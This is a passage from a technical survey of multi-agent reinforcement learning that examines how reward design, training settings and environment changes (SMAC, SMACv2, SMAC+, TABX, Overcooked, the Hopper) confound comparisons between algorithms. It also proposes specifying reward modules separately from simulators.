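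The original rewards give detailed guidance. In Plan-Path, a maze task, the planning agent earns most of its individual reward for moves that lie on a shortest path to the goal. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, it earns most of its individual reward for avoiding positions where a box gets stuck in a corner. Zhao and colleagues recognised that such rewards might explain their results, so they repeated the AT-GRPO training with an outcome-only reward, which gives agents points for solving the whole puzzle and for producing output in a valid format.

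The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by the larger of their two models, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Task | No training | GRPO, detailed reward | AT-GRPO, detailed reward | AT-GRPO, outcome only | GRPO, outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16 | 30 | 96 | 93 | not reported |
| Sudoku (4×4) | 72 | 99 | 99.5 | 99.5 | not reported |
| Plan-Path | 71 | 96 | 93 | 89 | not reported |

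Removing the detailed guidance lowered AT-GRPO's performance by at most four points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reward engineering does not confound their results. Few papers identify this problem and report an experiment to address it.

The experiment supports part of that conclusion by showing that AT-GRPO doesn't need the detailed rewards on these three tasks. But the baselines in the outcome-only comparison have the same scores as the untrained agents in the main results (with the Sokoban and Sudoku figures apparently swapped), and untrained agents don't learn from any reward. The more important comparison is with GRPO, which trails AT-GRPO by 66 points on Sokoban when both train on the detailed reward. Testing whether that gap depends on the reward would require training GRPO on the outcome-only reward too.

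Language models may also be less sensitive to sparse rewards than agents that start from nothing. GRPO learns only when the sampled answers receive different rewards. If each of four answers independently solves the puzzle with probability $p$, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4 .$$

The untrained pair solves 16% of Sokoban puzzles, and at $p = 0.16$ about half of all groups are informative. An untrained network in a hard game is closer to $p = 0.001$, where only one group in 250 is informative. The calculation simplifies a task with several turns, but it shows that whether a reward is sparse depends on the learner as well as the environment. The small effect in these puzzles is therefore weak evidence about StarCraft.

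Unusually, AT-GRPO also uses the reward to choose actions during training. It samples four answers and carries out the one with the highest reward. Under the detailed reward, it tends to follow moves on a shortest path and so trains on positions close to the goal. Under the outcome-only reward, most answers tie until one of them solves the puzzle. An algorithm that used rewards only for learning would lose less from a switch to the outcome-only reward, so the effect of a reward can depend on details of the algorithm that have nothing to do with credit assignment or exploration.

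### Dense and sparse rewards on the same StarCraft maps

The MASER study is one of the few that train several algorithms on the same maps under two rewards, one dense and one sparse. Jeon and colleagues compared MASER with QMIX, COMA, ROMA (which learns roles for the agents), MAVEN (which explores in a coordinated way) and LIIR (which learns a separate bonus reward for each agent) on the maps 3m, 8m, 2m_vs_1z and 2s3z. They ran each algorithm four times with the dense reward and ten times with the sparse one, and scored them by win rate.

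With the dense reward, most of the six algorithms did well on 3m, 8m and 2m_vs_1z, and some fell behind on 2s3z. With the sparse reward, QMIX and MAVEN still learned 3m, but every algorithm except MASER had difficulty on 8m and 2m_vs_1z. MASER was also far ahead on 2s3z.

The reward clearly affected the comparison. On 8m, a reader would conclude from the dense results that the choice among most of these algorithms hardly matters, and from the sparse results that only MASER works. The size of the lead changed, but this doesn't demonstrate a reversal, because the dense results don't show MASER clearly behind any rival that it outperformed under the sparse reward.

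Part of the change may come from the 100% ceiling on win rate. Two algorithms that both master an easy map get the same score, even if one needed half as much training. The sparse reward slows learning for every algorithm, which makes such differences visible at the end of training. Comparing how much training each algorithm needs to reach, say, a 50% win rate would help show whether the dense reward had removed MASER's advantage or only hidden it.

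The six algorithms also don't learn from equally sparse signals. MASER's subgoal penalties give its learner frequent feedback even when the environment gives almost none. LIIR also builds a bonus reward, while QMIX learns only from rewards for kills and victories. Adding rewards is a legitimate way to solve the problem, but it means "the same sparse reward" describes only what the environment provides, not what each algorithm trains on.

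*LAGMA* reports dense and sparse results for its own method, QMIX, MASER and other baselines, but its main comparison changes the maps along with the reward. The dense results come from 1c3s5z, 5m_vs_6m, MMM2 and 6h_vs_8z, the sparse ones come from the four maps that Jeon and colleagues used, and no map appears under both rewards. LAGMA comes out ahead in both settings, which is evidence that its advantage isn't confined to one of them. But if a baseline does better in one setting than in the other, the cause could be either the reward or the maps.

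*UneVEn* changes only one number in the reward, the penalty weight for allied losses, which it sets to 0.5 or 1. Testing a series of weights could show the weight at which one algorithm overtakes another, which comparing two very different rewards cannot.

In most of these studies, the researchers had something to gain from the result. MASER's designers built it for sparse rewards, and it beats the other methods when rewards are sparse. The paper that proposes learning without rewards reports that rewards are fragile. Li and Li propose individual rewards and find them better than shared ones, and Zhao and colleagues find that their algorithm hardly needs the detailed rewards. Lee and colleagues had no new method to promote, and they found little effect. The results may still be correct, but the published experiments are not a random sample of possible rewards, since researchers tend to add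 a second reward when they expect it to favour their method.

### Training settings chosen for one reward

Changing only the reward may not isolate its effect, because the training settings stay the same, and somebody chose them while using a particular reward.

Li and Li, for example, chose the batch size, the target network's update interval and the final exploration rate by testing drones with individual rewards on the 5×5 grid. They then compared individual and shared rewards at the same exploration rate. The shared reward might have done better with settings tuned for it.

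In the Connector experiment, IPPO uses settings from an earlier paper, and the new paper describes no separate tuning for each reward. This could matter a lot because the rewards have very different scales. Under the default reward, ten unconnected agents together lose 0.3 points per step. If starting squares and targets are random, the average distance between them on a 10×10 grid is about 6.6 squares, so under the negative-distance reward the team loses about 66 points per step at the start, 220 times as much. Unless the program rescales distances or rewards, IPPO's critic has to learn far larger numbers with a learning rate chosen for small ones. A poor result could then be due to the reward's scale, which multiplying by a constant would fix, rather than the information the reward contains.

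Jeon and colleagues list one set of settings for each baseline and none specifically for the sparse reward. The most obvious concern is exploration, because their algorithms start by acting at random and soon shift to the action they currently estimate to be best. That may suit a reward that arrives at every step, but with a sparse reward an agent might need to explore for much longer before it has anything to learn from. Retuning might therefore remove some of the baselines' failures under the sparse reward.

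Suppose an algorithm could win 60% of its games under either of two rewards, but needs a different learning rate for each. If its designers tuned it on the first reward, an experiment that keeps those settings might find a 60% win rate under the first and 40% under the second. A user who swaps the reward and changes nothing else would see this 20-point drop, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which reward is better, since retuning would remove it. If a rival algorithm worked with the same learning rate under both rewards, the fixed settings could also make the algorithms' ranking appear to change.

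Researchers can answer the second question by retuning every algorithm for every reward, but this takes more computation. With six algorithms, two rewards and 20 settings for each combination, they need 240 training runs per map before the final comparison, and more if they try each setting several times. This may explain why so few papers include this retuning.

### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

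Conversely, designers can adjust the reward until a particular algorithm learns well. Two single-agent studies show how this happens.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, generated random reward functions that all had the same optimal policy. Q-learning reached that policy at very different speeds depending on the reward. Since the environment, algorithm and optimal policy were the same throughout, the difference must have come from how well each reward guided learning.

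The usefulness of a reward depends in turn on the learner. For example, a Q-learner in a maze might start with all its value estimates at zero. One reward gives 1 point at the exit, and another takes away 1 point for every step before the exit. With discounting, both make the shortest route optimal. The exit reward leaves all the estimates equal until the learner reaches the exit by chance. The step penalty soon lowers the estimate for each action the learner tries, so it favors untried actions and keeps moving into new parts of the maze.

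If the estimates start at 1 instead, then under the exit reward with a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate for an action that doesn't reach the exit falls towards 0.99, below the estimates for untried actions. This learner therefore explores systematically under the exit reward as well as the step penalty. It would far outperform the learner that starts at zero in an experiment with the exit reward, but the two might perform almost equally with the step penalty. A designer who tested only the learner that starts at zero would choose the step penalty and not notice that it hides the other learner's advantage.

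Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this kind of overfitting directly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They compared many possible rewards in a small grid world, where an agent has to find food and water, by how well agents did on the true goal. They found that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm, and even to its settings, so that it works worse with others. They also watched experts design rewards by trial and error, as practitioners usually do, and again found signs of overfitting.

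For a benchmark, this means that the default reward may favour whichever algorithm its designers used while writing it. The favoured algorithm would lead the published tables even if a rival was just as good with a reward of its own. I know of no evidence that this happened with SMAC,

 but nobody appears to have tested for it either.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions, as in *GARDEN* (2026), which makes it easy to try many of them. In an earlier system, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards as code, a PPO learner trained on each one, and GPT-4 then used the training statistics to write improved versions. This is a faster form of the trial and error that Booth and colleagues studied. In both, every reward is evaluated by how well one particular learner does with it.

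The size of the resulting bias depends on how similar two algorithms' tastes in rewards are. Suppose that algorithms A and B are equally good on average. Across possible rewards, each one's long-run win rate follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two win rates have correlation $\rho$. Someone tries $n$ rewards with A and keeps the best. If $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, A's expected win rate is $c_n\sigma$ above average and B's is $\rho\,c_n\sigma$ above average. A's expected lead is then

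$$(1 - \rho)\,c_n\,\sigma .$$

For 16 candidates, $c_n$ is about 1.77. With $\sigma = 10$ points and $\rho = 0.5$, A leads by about 9 points although neither algorithm is better. More training runs on the chosen reward would not remove this lead, because it comes from how well the reward suits A, not from chance. If each reward suits both algorithms equally well ($\rho = 1$), the lead disappears. An experiment that trained several algorithms on a few dozen rewards in one environment could estimate $\rho$.

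The comparison becomes more unequal if researchers search for a reward that suits their own method and leave the baselines on the benchmark's default reward. In the same example, the baseline would stay at its average and trail by almost 18 points. Giving each algorithm its own search, with the same number of candidates and the same amount of training, would be fairer. But that experiment compares combinations of an algorithm and a reward search, so it can't show which algorithm is better on a given reward.

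Automated search also makes it harder to know which reward an algorithm trained on. A language model may write a different reward each time it receives the same prompt, so two runs of the same published method can use different rewards. Readers would need the final reward code for every run to tell whether a difference in win rate came from the learner or the reward.

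## Experiments that change the environment, with the reward fixed or changed as well

Researchers can also keep the reward fixed and change the environment. If the results then change, a different reward rule can't be the cause. But an environment has several parts, and a study that changes the map, the agents' vision and the enemies' starting positions together can't show which change mattered. Most of the evidence comes from papers that introduce a new benchmark and compare it with an old one, and some of these comparisons change the reward too.

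### Random starts in SMACv2

Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2 because agents could often win SMAC battles knowing only the time step and their own ID. They trained *open-loop* versions of MAPPO and QMIX, which saw only this information, and compared them with the ordinary versions over three training runs. On four maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, open-loop MAPPO won as often as ordinary MAPPO. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m it did much worse but still won often. Open-loop QMIX learned some of the maps that open-loop MAPPO did not, such as MMM2. Both failed only on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

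The open-loop agents also received SMAC's list of available actions, which reveals which enemies are close because an agent can attack an enemy only within a certain range. This information is not enough to win by itself, though. Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop MAPPO in the same way on SMACv2, and it didn't learn a good policy on any map.

In a second test, they trained QMIX normally and then trained another network to predict its Q-values with either all or none of the information about units. On nine SMAC maps, hiding the information increased the prediction error by 1% to 7% of the average Q-value. On three SMACv2 scenarios with five units per side, the increase was 12% to 18%. This test depends on the reward as well as the environment, because Q-values are expected returns. If a team always won and its only reward was 1 point for winning, every position it reached would be worth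 1 point without discounting. A network could predict this value without any information about units, however varied the battles were.

SMACv2 makes three main changes to the environment:

- Each unit's type is random, with two common types and one rare type per race.
- Starting positions are random. Either the two teams mirror each other or the enemies surround the agents.
- Sight and attack ranges depend on the unit type, whereas SMAC uses the same ranges for all units.

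Agents also observe their own position and the direction they are facing. The reward is nearly the same as in SMAC, but Ellis and colleagues fixed the bug that let agents earn points when enemies healed.

As in SMAC, the share of the available points that comes from winning depends on the enemies' health, so randomising the units also randomises that share. Under SMAC's default points, the bonus for winning is 42% of the points available against five Marines and 23% against five Marauders, which have 125 hit points each.

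To find out which changes made SMACv2 hard, Ellis and colleagues removed each one separately and retrained MAPPO on the five-unit scenarios. MAPPO won almost every battle when starting positions were fixed. Restricting the unit types also made the battles much easier in most cases, while restoring SMAC's fixed ranges helped only a little. If unit types were still random in the test with fixed positions, then random unit types alone are not hard for MAPPO, and most of the difficulty comes from combining them with random positions.

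These tests keep the reward rule fixed and isolate random starts well. The range test is less specific, because sight range affects what agents observe and attack range affects which actions they can choose. The tests use only MAPPO, so they can't show whether random starts change the ranking of algorithms. In the main SMACv2 comparison, QMIX scored far higher than MAPPO on two scenarios and about the same on most others, although recent versions of both had nearly perfect scores on SMAC. SMAC may have been too easy to reveal a difference that already existed.

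### Enemies that the agents must find

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenges+* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2022) presents SMAC+, a benchmark for learning "without Precise Reward Functions". Agents still earn points for damaging, killing and defeating enemies, as in SMAC, although the phrase suggests that these detailed rewards were removed. In SMAC, the enemies usually approach the agents, who soon have targets, whereas in SMAC+'s offensive scenarios the agents have to find the enemies first. This makes rewards rarer, even though the reward rule is much the same.

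SMAC+ changes much else about the environment. Shots fired uphill hit only half the time, tanks can switch to a long-range mode, and agents can destroy buildings. By default, agents within communication range also share what they see. Comparing SMAC with SMAC+ therefore can't show that the need to search caused a difference in results.

Comparisons within SMAC+ are more useful. The table shows average win rates over three training runs. MADDPG gives each agent a critic that sees every agent's actions during training, while DRIMA learns the whole range of possible returns, not just their average.

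| Scenario | QMIX | MADDPG | DRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, infantry | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Defence, armoured | 33% | 91% | 99% |
| Defence, outnumbered | 1% | 78% | 99% |
| Offence, near | 64% | 58% | 96% |
| Offence, distant | 65% | 30% | 100% |
| Offence, complicated | 63% | 25% | 98% |

MADDPG leads QMIX in all three defensive scenarios and trails it in all three offensive ones. If this pattern is real, changing the environment is enough to reverse the ranking of two algorithms. MADDPG's lead when outnumbered is convincing, since it won at least 72% of its battles in every run and QMIX never won more than 3%. The evidence from the offensive scenarios is much weaker. In the distant scenario, QMIX's three runs ended at 0%, 100% and 94%, and MADDPG's at 91%, 0% and 0%. Kim and colleagues explain that a team usually wins once it has learned to find the enemy, so luck in early exploration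 can decide a run.

Two harder offensive scenarios provide a cleaner comparison. They have the same units on both sides, but the enemies are spread out in one and gathered in the other. DRIMA won 95% of its battles against the spread-out enemies and 11% against the gathered ones, which can all fire at once. The scenario descriptions list no other difference, so the enemies' starting positions probably explain the gap.

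In the infantry scenario, Kim and colleagues also tested observations separately by turning off the sharing of what agents see. VDN's win rate hardly changed, but its agents fought differently. Without sharing, they stood at the entrance to the hill and fought head-on, whereas with sharing, one soldier distracted the enemies while the others hid behind buildings. This is a single case study, but it shows that changing the environment can alter behaviour with little effect on the win rate.

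### Predicting partners

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built a small game to test when agents need to observe and remember. Four agents form a ring, and each sees only its two neighbours' previous actions. At every step, each agent chooses an action and predicts the others' actions. The team's reward depends on how accurate the predictions are.

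IPPO agents were trained with and without memory, and with and without observations. All four versions did well, scoring between 8.9 and 10.0. Even the agents without observations succeeded, because they settled into habits their teammates could predict.

The researchers then replaced two of the trained agents with partners that followed fixed cycles of actions, and scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8. They conclude that the learned habits were brittle, which is plausible, but the highest possible score would also have fallen if the fixed partners made poor predictions or none. The team's reward counts every agent's predictions, and the researchers describe only the fixed partners' actions.

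The more important test trained new agents with two fixed partners from the start. Each partner repeats an action for a few steps before moving to the next, and begins each episode at a random point in its cycle. Agents with memory learned to predict their partners, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. These versions of IPPO had performed almost equally well in the original game, so changing the partners produced large differences between them under the same reward rule.

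Replacing learning partners with cyclic ones changes the dynamics the learners experience, and starting those partners at a random point in the cycle changes the starting state. A further run in which the partners always started at the same point could separate the two changes. A blind agent with memory could then learn to count steps, so if it succeeded, the random start would have caused its earlier failure.

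Tessera and colleagues also removed all observations in MaBrax, where each agent controls part of a simulated robot. Blind agents still earned meaningful returns on several robots. This experiment changes only the observations, so it directly tests how much the agents need them to earn that reward.

### The memory gap and private information

In a larger audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, the same group (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) trained IPPO and MAPPO with and without memory on 37 scenarios from MPE, SMAX, Overcooked, Hanabi and MaBrax. They ran each version ten times, but left out MAPPO on the original Overcooked because agents there already see everything.

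Their *memory gap* is

$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\text{with memory}) - J(\text{without memory}),$$

where $J$ is the average return in tests after training. They counted a scenario as benefiting from memory if the gap was statistically significant and the agents' actions depended on their history. By this standard, memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios, or 43.2%. These were all three MPE tasks, all 12 SMAX maps and one of the five MaBrax robots. Memory did not significantly help in Hanabi or in any Overcooked layout.

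Memory may be useful even where agents with it score no higher than agents without it. In one original Overcooked layout, agents with memory earned 220 points less in the median comparison, perhaps because networks with memory are harder to train. A better learning algorithm might therefore let agents benefit from memory where these agents did not.

The gap also depends on the reward. Suppose an agent briefly sees a red or blue light and later has to choose between a red and a blue door. If it earns 1 point for opening the door that matches the light, an agent with memory can always earn the point, while one without memory earns it half the time, so the gap is 0.5. If either door earns the point, the gap is zero, although the light, doors and observations are the same. Tessera and colleagues computed their gaps for policies trained on particular rewards, so their 43.2% describes pairs of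 environment and reward.

Their second measure, *private information flow*, asks whether one agent's information helps predict another's action. For agents $i$ and $j$, it is

$$\text{PIF}_{i \to j} = I\big(\tau^i, O^i;\, A^j \mid \tau^j, O^j\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is an agent's history, $O$ is its current observation, and $A^j$ is the action of agent $j$. Mutual information, written $I$, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The measure is how much knowing what agent $i$ has seen and done reduces uncertainty about $j$'s action, when everything $j$ has seen and done is already known. Tessera and colleagues divide this reduction by the uncertainty that remained before adding $i$'s information.

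Tessera and colleagues compared each result with the average for data in which they had shuffled the actions. One of the five layouts in the original Overcooked (20%) exceeded this baseline, as did nine of the 11 (82%) in Overcooked V2, a redesign that hides some information from each agent. They argue that this difference validates the measure, because the redesign was meant to make private information matter.

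The comparison changes more than the observations. Six of the 11 V2 layouts are new, and agents on those layouts trained and received extra rewards for intermediate steps for three times as long. A layout counted if any tested version of the algorithms exceeded the baseline, which gave each V2 layout four chances and each original layout two. The private-information measure also describes trained policies, so a different reward could change it even if the observations stayed the same.

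The measure also has a mathematical problem, because its exact value is zero in any environment when agents act independently. Each agent chooses its action using only its own history and observation, plus its own randomness, so once agent $j$'s history and observation are known, agent $i$'s information can't improve the prediction of $j$'s action. Estimates can still be positive because the calculation uses limited samples and can't extract everything from $j$'s own information. Shuffling the actions doesn't correct for this, because it also breaks the link between $j$'s action and $j$'s observation. The rise from 20% to 82% matches the redesign's purpose, but it is weak evidence that the agents relied on private information.

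On SMAX, the measure exceeded the baseline on six of the nine maps modelled on SMAC and two of the three modelled on SMACv2, or 67% of each. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have made private information more important, but three maps are too few to tell.

The audit also examines agents' behaviour in three MPE tasks. Memory adds 14.8 points to the return in Speaker-Listener, where one agent sees the goal and has to describe it to another, and 2.5 points in Spread. Tessera and colleagues attribute the differences in behaviour mainly to how information reaches the agents. But the reward differs too, because Speaker-Listener requires an agent to reach a particular goal and Spread requires the team to cover several landmarks. Giving the speaker a richer set of messages without changing the rest of the task would test their explanation.

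### One battle in two simulators

TABX is a battle simulator whose users can change the units, terrain and opponents without editing the code. Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) recreated three SMAX battles in TABX and trained MAPPO and IPPO in both simulators. They matched the units and the effects of actions as closely as they could. On 2s3z and 6h_vs_8z, TABX was harder for the agents. On 5m_vs_6m, agents trained in TABX learned more slowly at first but overtook those trained in SMAX after about 2 million steps.

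Lee and colleagues attribute these differences to the dynamics. In SMAX, an agent chooses an enemy to attack, but in TABX it has to turn and aim, and its attack affects only what is directly in front of it. The observations differ too, because agents in TABX see only a fan-shaped area ahead.

The reward probably differs too. At every step, TABX pays the change in

$$\text{average ally health} - \text{average enemy health},$$

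with health measured as a fraction of the maximum, and it adds 1 for a win or subtracts 1 for a loss. SMAX's default reward is based on damage to enemies and the final result. Suppose five Marines kill five of six enemies without hurting the last one, and then die. In TABX they earn $\tfrac56 - 1 - 1 = -1.17$, because they lose points for their own deaths as well as for the defeat. Lee and colleagues note that the penalty for losing often makes agents avoid combat, which could also slow learning. They don't mention matching the rewards, so this comparison can't assign the differences to the dynamics.

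TABX's own scenarios all use the same reward rule, so comparing them is a better test of whether the environment affects the ranking. Over five training runs, IPPO beat MAPPO on three of the eight scenarios (crossfire, vsrangers and ambush). In these three, each agent can see most of what it needs, so giving MAPPO's critic the full state helps little. In clover and ribbon, the agents start facing different directions and miss important enemies, and MAPPO's critic estimated future rewards much more accurately than IPPO's.

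These results suggest that how much a centralised critic helps depends on what agents can see. But the scenarios also differ in their units and terrain. Lee and colleagues could test this explanation more directly by changing only the directions the agents face at the start of clover.

### The Hopper

The single-agent study *Can we hop in general?* shows how much researchers can learn by changing some features separately. It compares the OpenAI Gym and DeepMind Control Suite versions of the Hopper, a popular simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The paper tests four algorithms, three of which learn from the reward. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model that predicts what will happen next.

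MBPO and ALM match or outperform SAC on the Gym version. On the DeepMind version, SAC does poorly, but MBPO and ALM earn no reward. A researcher might therefore recommend a model-based method after testing only on Gym, or SAC after testing only on DeepMind's version.

The two versions differ in at least three ways. DeepMind's robot has an extra body segment and joint. DeepMind's reward always lies between 0 and 1, while Gym's combines a bonus for staying upright, a reward for speed and a small penalty for effort. Gym also ends the episode when the robot falls, while DeepMind's episodes run for 1,000 steps even if it falls.

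Termination is a likely cause because it changes what the learner experiences. Suppose an untrained robot falls after 50 steps and can't get up. If the episode ends at each fall, 1,000 steps of training contain 20 attempts at hopping. If the episode continues after the fall, they contain one attempt followed by 950 steps on the ground. Continuing the episode makes the reward effectively sparser, although the reward rule is the same.

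To test this explanation, the researchers ran a third version, which is Gym without termination. They trained 30 agents per algorithm.

| Version | Robot's body | Reward | Ends after a fall | SAC | ALM | MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | Gym | Gym | Yes | Succeeds | As good or better | As good or better |
| Gym, modified | Gym | Gym | No | Similar to Gym | Similar to Gym | Struggles |
| DeepMind | Extra joint | DeepMind | No | Struggles | Earns nothing | Earns nothing |

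The first two rows differ only in termination. ALM does about as well in both, so removing termination doesn't by itself explain its failure on the DeepMind version. MBPO already struggles in the second row, so termination may explain part of its failure. The body and the reward both change between the second and third rows, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Termination could still matter for ALM in combination with something else. For example, it might be harmless with Gym's reward but essential with DeepMind's. Two bodies, two rewards and two termination rules make eight possible versions, and the study tested three. Adding termination to DeepMind's version would test for this combination, and running Gym's body with DeepMind's reward would help separate the effect of the body from that of the reward.

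The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, ignores the environment's reward and learns a set of behaviours that are easy to tell apart. On Gym, earlier researchers found that it learned various ways of moving. On DeepMind's version, the robot moved straight into different poses and stayed there. The difference in rewards can't explain this change. The researchers attribute it to the missing termination rule, since a robot that can lie on the ground without ending the episode can produce distinct poses without moving much. That explanation is plausible, but they report no DIAYN run on Gym without termination, so the extra joint could also have contributed.

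### Starting states, observations and transitions

The remedy for a failure depends on which part of the environment causes it. A team that loses because the enemies start somewhere new may need more varied training. A team that can't see the enemies may need memory or communication, and one that keeps missing its shots may need to learn to aim. A benchmark that combines these difficulties can show that an algorithm fails without showing which remedy to try.

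The parts also interact. In the prediction game, the partners' random starting points matter because the agents can't see them. If each partner displayed its position in the cycle to every agent, an agent without memory could predict the next action. If the partners always started at the same point, an agent that could count steps would not need to see their positions. Either change could make the task easy, so attributing all the difficulty to either random starts or missing observations would be misleading.

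The evidence is strongest for starting states. Fixed starting positions made SMACv2 easy for MAPPO, and gathering the enemies together made DRIMA's win rate collapse in SMAC+. The cleanest tests of observations blinded the MaBrax agents and stopped the StarCraft agents from sharing what they saw, but neither compared how different algorithms responded. None of these studies isolates a change to the physical rules of a multi-agent environment. A simple way to do so would be to let shots fired uphill in SMAC+ always hit, keep the maps, observations and rewards the same, and retrain QMIX and MADDPG.

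## Specifying and distributing rewards separately from environments

Changing the reward while keeping the environment fixed, or the reverse, would be easier if the two were separate programs. The environment would return observations and a list of named events, such as damage, kills and victories. A reward module would then turn those events into a number for each agent:

```
obs, events, done = env.step(actions)
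rewards = reward_module(events)
```

A separate reward module would have its own name and version number, so researchers could state exactly which reward their agents trained on. Others could use the same module in any environment that reports the same events. No widely used multi-agent benchmark appears to work entirely like this, but many do part of it.

### SMAC's reward as a module

SMAC's default reward needs only a few lines:

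```
class SmacDefault:
    version = "1.0"

    def reset(self, enemies):
        health = sum(e.health + e.shield for e in enemies)
        self.scale = 20 / (health + 10 * len(enemies) + 200)

    def __call__(self, events):
        damage = events["enemy_health_lost"]  # negative if enemies heal
        kills = events["enemies_killed"]
        won = events["battle_won"]
        r = self.scale * (abs(damage + 10 * kills) + 200 * won)
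        return {agent: r for agent in events["agents"]}
```

The `reset` function calculates the scaling once per battle, and the rest of the code runs at every step. A reader can see that the absolute value rewards agents when enemies heal, that allied losses carry no penalty, and that every agent receives the same reward. To reward only victory, a researcher would change one line to `r = won` and rename the module. The version with SMACv2's fix for the healing bug would be labelled 2.0, and older results would keep the label 1.0.

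The simulator has to report the events that a reward depends on. PyTorch's wrapper for SMACv2 reports whether the team won and how many allies died. These are enough to compute a win-only reward or a penalty for deaths, but not SMAC's default reward. The reward that Kapoor and colleagues used also requires the simulator to report which agent dealt any damage, because each agent is rewarded for the damage it deals.

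An event can also omit information that the reward needs. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, studied Overcooked's built-in bonus of 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, which a cook earns whether or not the soup matches an order. They trained two cooks on the built-in rewards, and in 150 test episodes the cooks delivered 407 soups. All were invalid, and 386 contained one onion instead of three. A module that received only the event "soup picked up" could not fix this with any choice of weight, because the event does not include the soup's contents.

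### Flags, wrappers and reward classes

Many benchmarks let users change the reward through settings. In `battle_v4`, a task in the Farama Foundation's MAgent2 library, two teams of 81 agents fight each other. By default, an agent loses 0.1 points for attacking and gains 0.2 for hitting an opponent, so an ordinary hit earns 0.1 overall. If a user raises the attack penalty to 0.3, an ordinary hit loses 0.1 instead, but the task is still called `battle_v4`, so readers can't tell from the name that the reward has changed.

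A paper can report a named reward function more easily than a list of settings. In MiniWoB, a set of single-agent web-browsing tasks, the reward for success normally shrinks as time runs out. The Farama Foundation's *Reward* page explains that users can choose a different "reward processor", such as `get_binary_reward`, when they create the environment.

A wrapper is a program that sits between the environment and the learner. It can change the reward without any edits to the simulator, as DI-engine does for SMAC, but it can use only the information the environment passes on. If it receives only SMAC's total reward, it can't be used to distinguish 20 points of damage from 10 points of damage and a kill, because both give the same total.

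The simulator hisss, in which several snakes compete, defines the reward in a separate class with its own settings. This class is close to a reward module, but it receives only whether the game has ended, the number of players and which players remain, so it can reward snakes for surviving or winning but not for eating food.

Even when the reward is specified separately from the environment, the termination rule may still encode part of the original goal. MiniHack's *Reward Function* page describes single-agent dungeon tasks where reaching a staircase earns 1 point and ends the episode. If a user replaced that reward with one for each new room visited, the agent would learn to avoid the staircase, because reaching it would prevent the agent from collecting more reward.

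Other benchmarks make everything except the reward easy to change. For example, Lee and colleagues list four groups of shareable settings in TABX, and the reward is not one of them.

### Task systems

*Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) lets users define their own tasks for agents. Neural MMO is a simulated online game, usually with 128 agents that forage, trade and fight. Earlier versions had fixed objectives, defined only through the reward. In version 2.0, users can access the full state of the game and a separate record of events, such as successful hits. A user writes a *predicate*, a function that reads this information and returns a number from 0 (no progress) to 1 (complete), and assigns it to agents as a task.

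One example measures progress towards killing ten other players. Each kill adds 0.06, the first adds an extra 0.1 and the third an extra 0.3, so progress is 0.16 after one kill, 0.58 after three and 1 after ten. The code specifies which agents' behaviour counts separately from which agent receives the reward. In another example, agent 1 earns a reward when agent 2 dies. Researchers can therefore switch from individual to common rewards without redefining the events.

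A predicate still does not fully specify a reward. Suppose a team makes its third kill halfway through a 1,000-step episode and then makes no more. A program that rewards only increases in progress would give the team 0.58 points in total. A program that adds the current progress value to the reward at every step would give it at least 290 points and would strongly favour early kills.

The training software also has to support the new tasks. Suárez and colleagues planned team tasks for the competition that accompanied the release, but postponed them because of limitations in learning libraries. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) still cites Neural MMO 2.0 as a benchmark for large populations, but this does not show how many researchers use its task system.

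XLand, from DeepMind, divides each task into a world, goals and co-players, so one world can host many goals. Treating the co-players separately is also useful because each agent experiences the others' behaviour as part of the dynamics. But Suárez and colleagues point out that XLand is not open-source, needs more computation than most academic groups have access to and mostly explores games for two agents. The later XLand-MiniGrid is similar in style but has only one agent.

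### Reward machines

A *reward machine* lets rewards depend on what has already happened. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them and assigning rewards. In the paper's main example, a robot has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without breaking any decorations.

| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
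|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Robot picks up coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |

A *labelling function* gives the machine the events that have occurred. Anyone who writes such a function for another building can use the same machine there.

The robot's policy needs the reward machine's state as an input, because reaching the office earns a point only if the robot has the coffee. Replacing one reward machine with another can therefore change the agent's observations as well as its reward. As with a record of past pickups, researchers can keep the observations the same across conditions by always including every machine's state.

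The machine also controls termination, since breaking a decoration ends the episode. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an equivalent formal version in which the world continues but the agent receives no further reward. The returns are the same, but the learner's experience may differ a lot, as it can with the Hopper. To change only the reward, an experiment would need the same termination rule for all its machines, such as a fixed number of steps.

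Reward machines cannot express every reward that depends on the past, because a machine with finitely many states can't keep an unbounded count. They can also become very large. A machine that rewards a warehouse robot only the first time it picks up each of ten shelves needs a state for every combination of shelves already picked up, or $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states.

Reward machines like the one in the table take only true-or-false events as input, so they would need a separate event for every possible amount of damage to express SMAC's damage reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues' general version can calculate a reward directly from the environment's states and actions. But a general machine with one state is an ordinary reward function, and it may depend on the details of one simulator.

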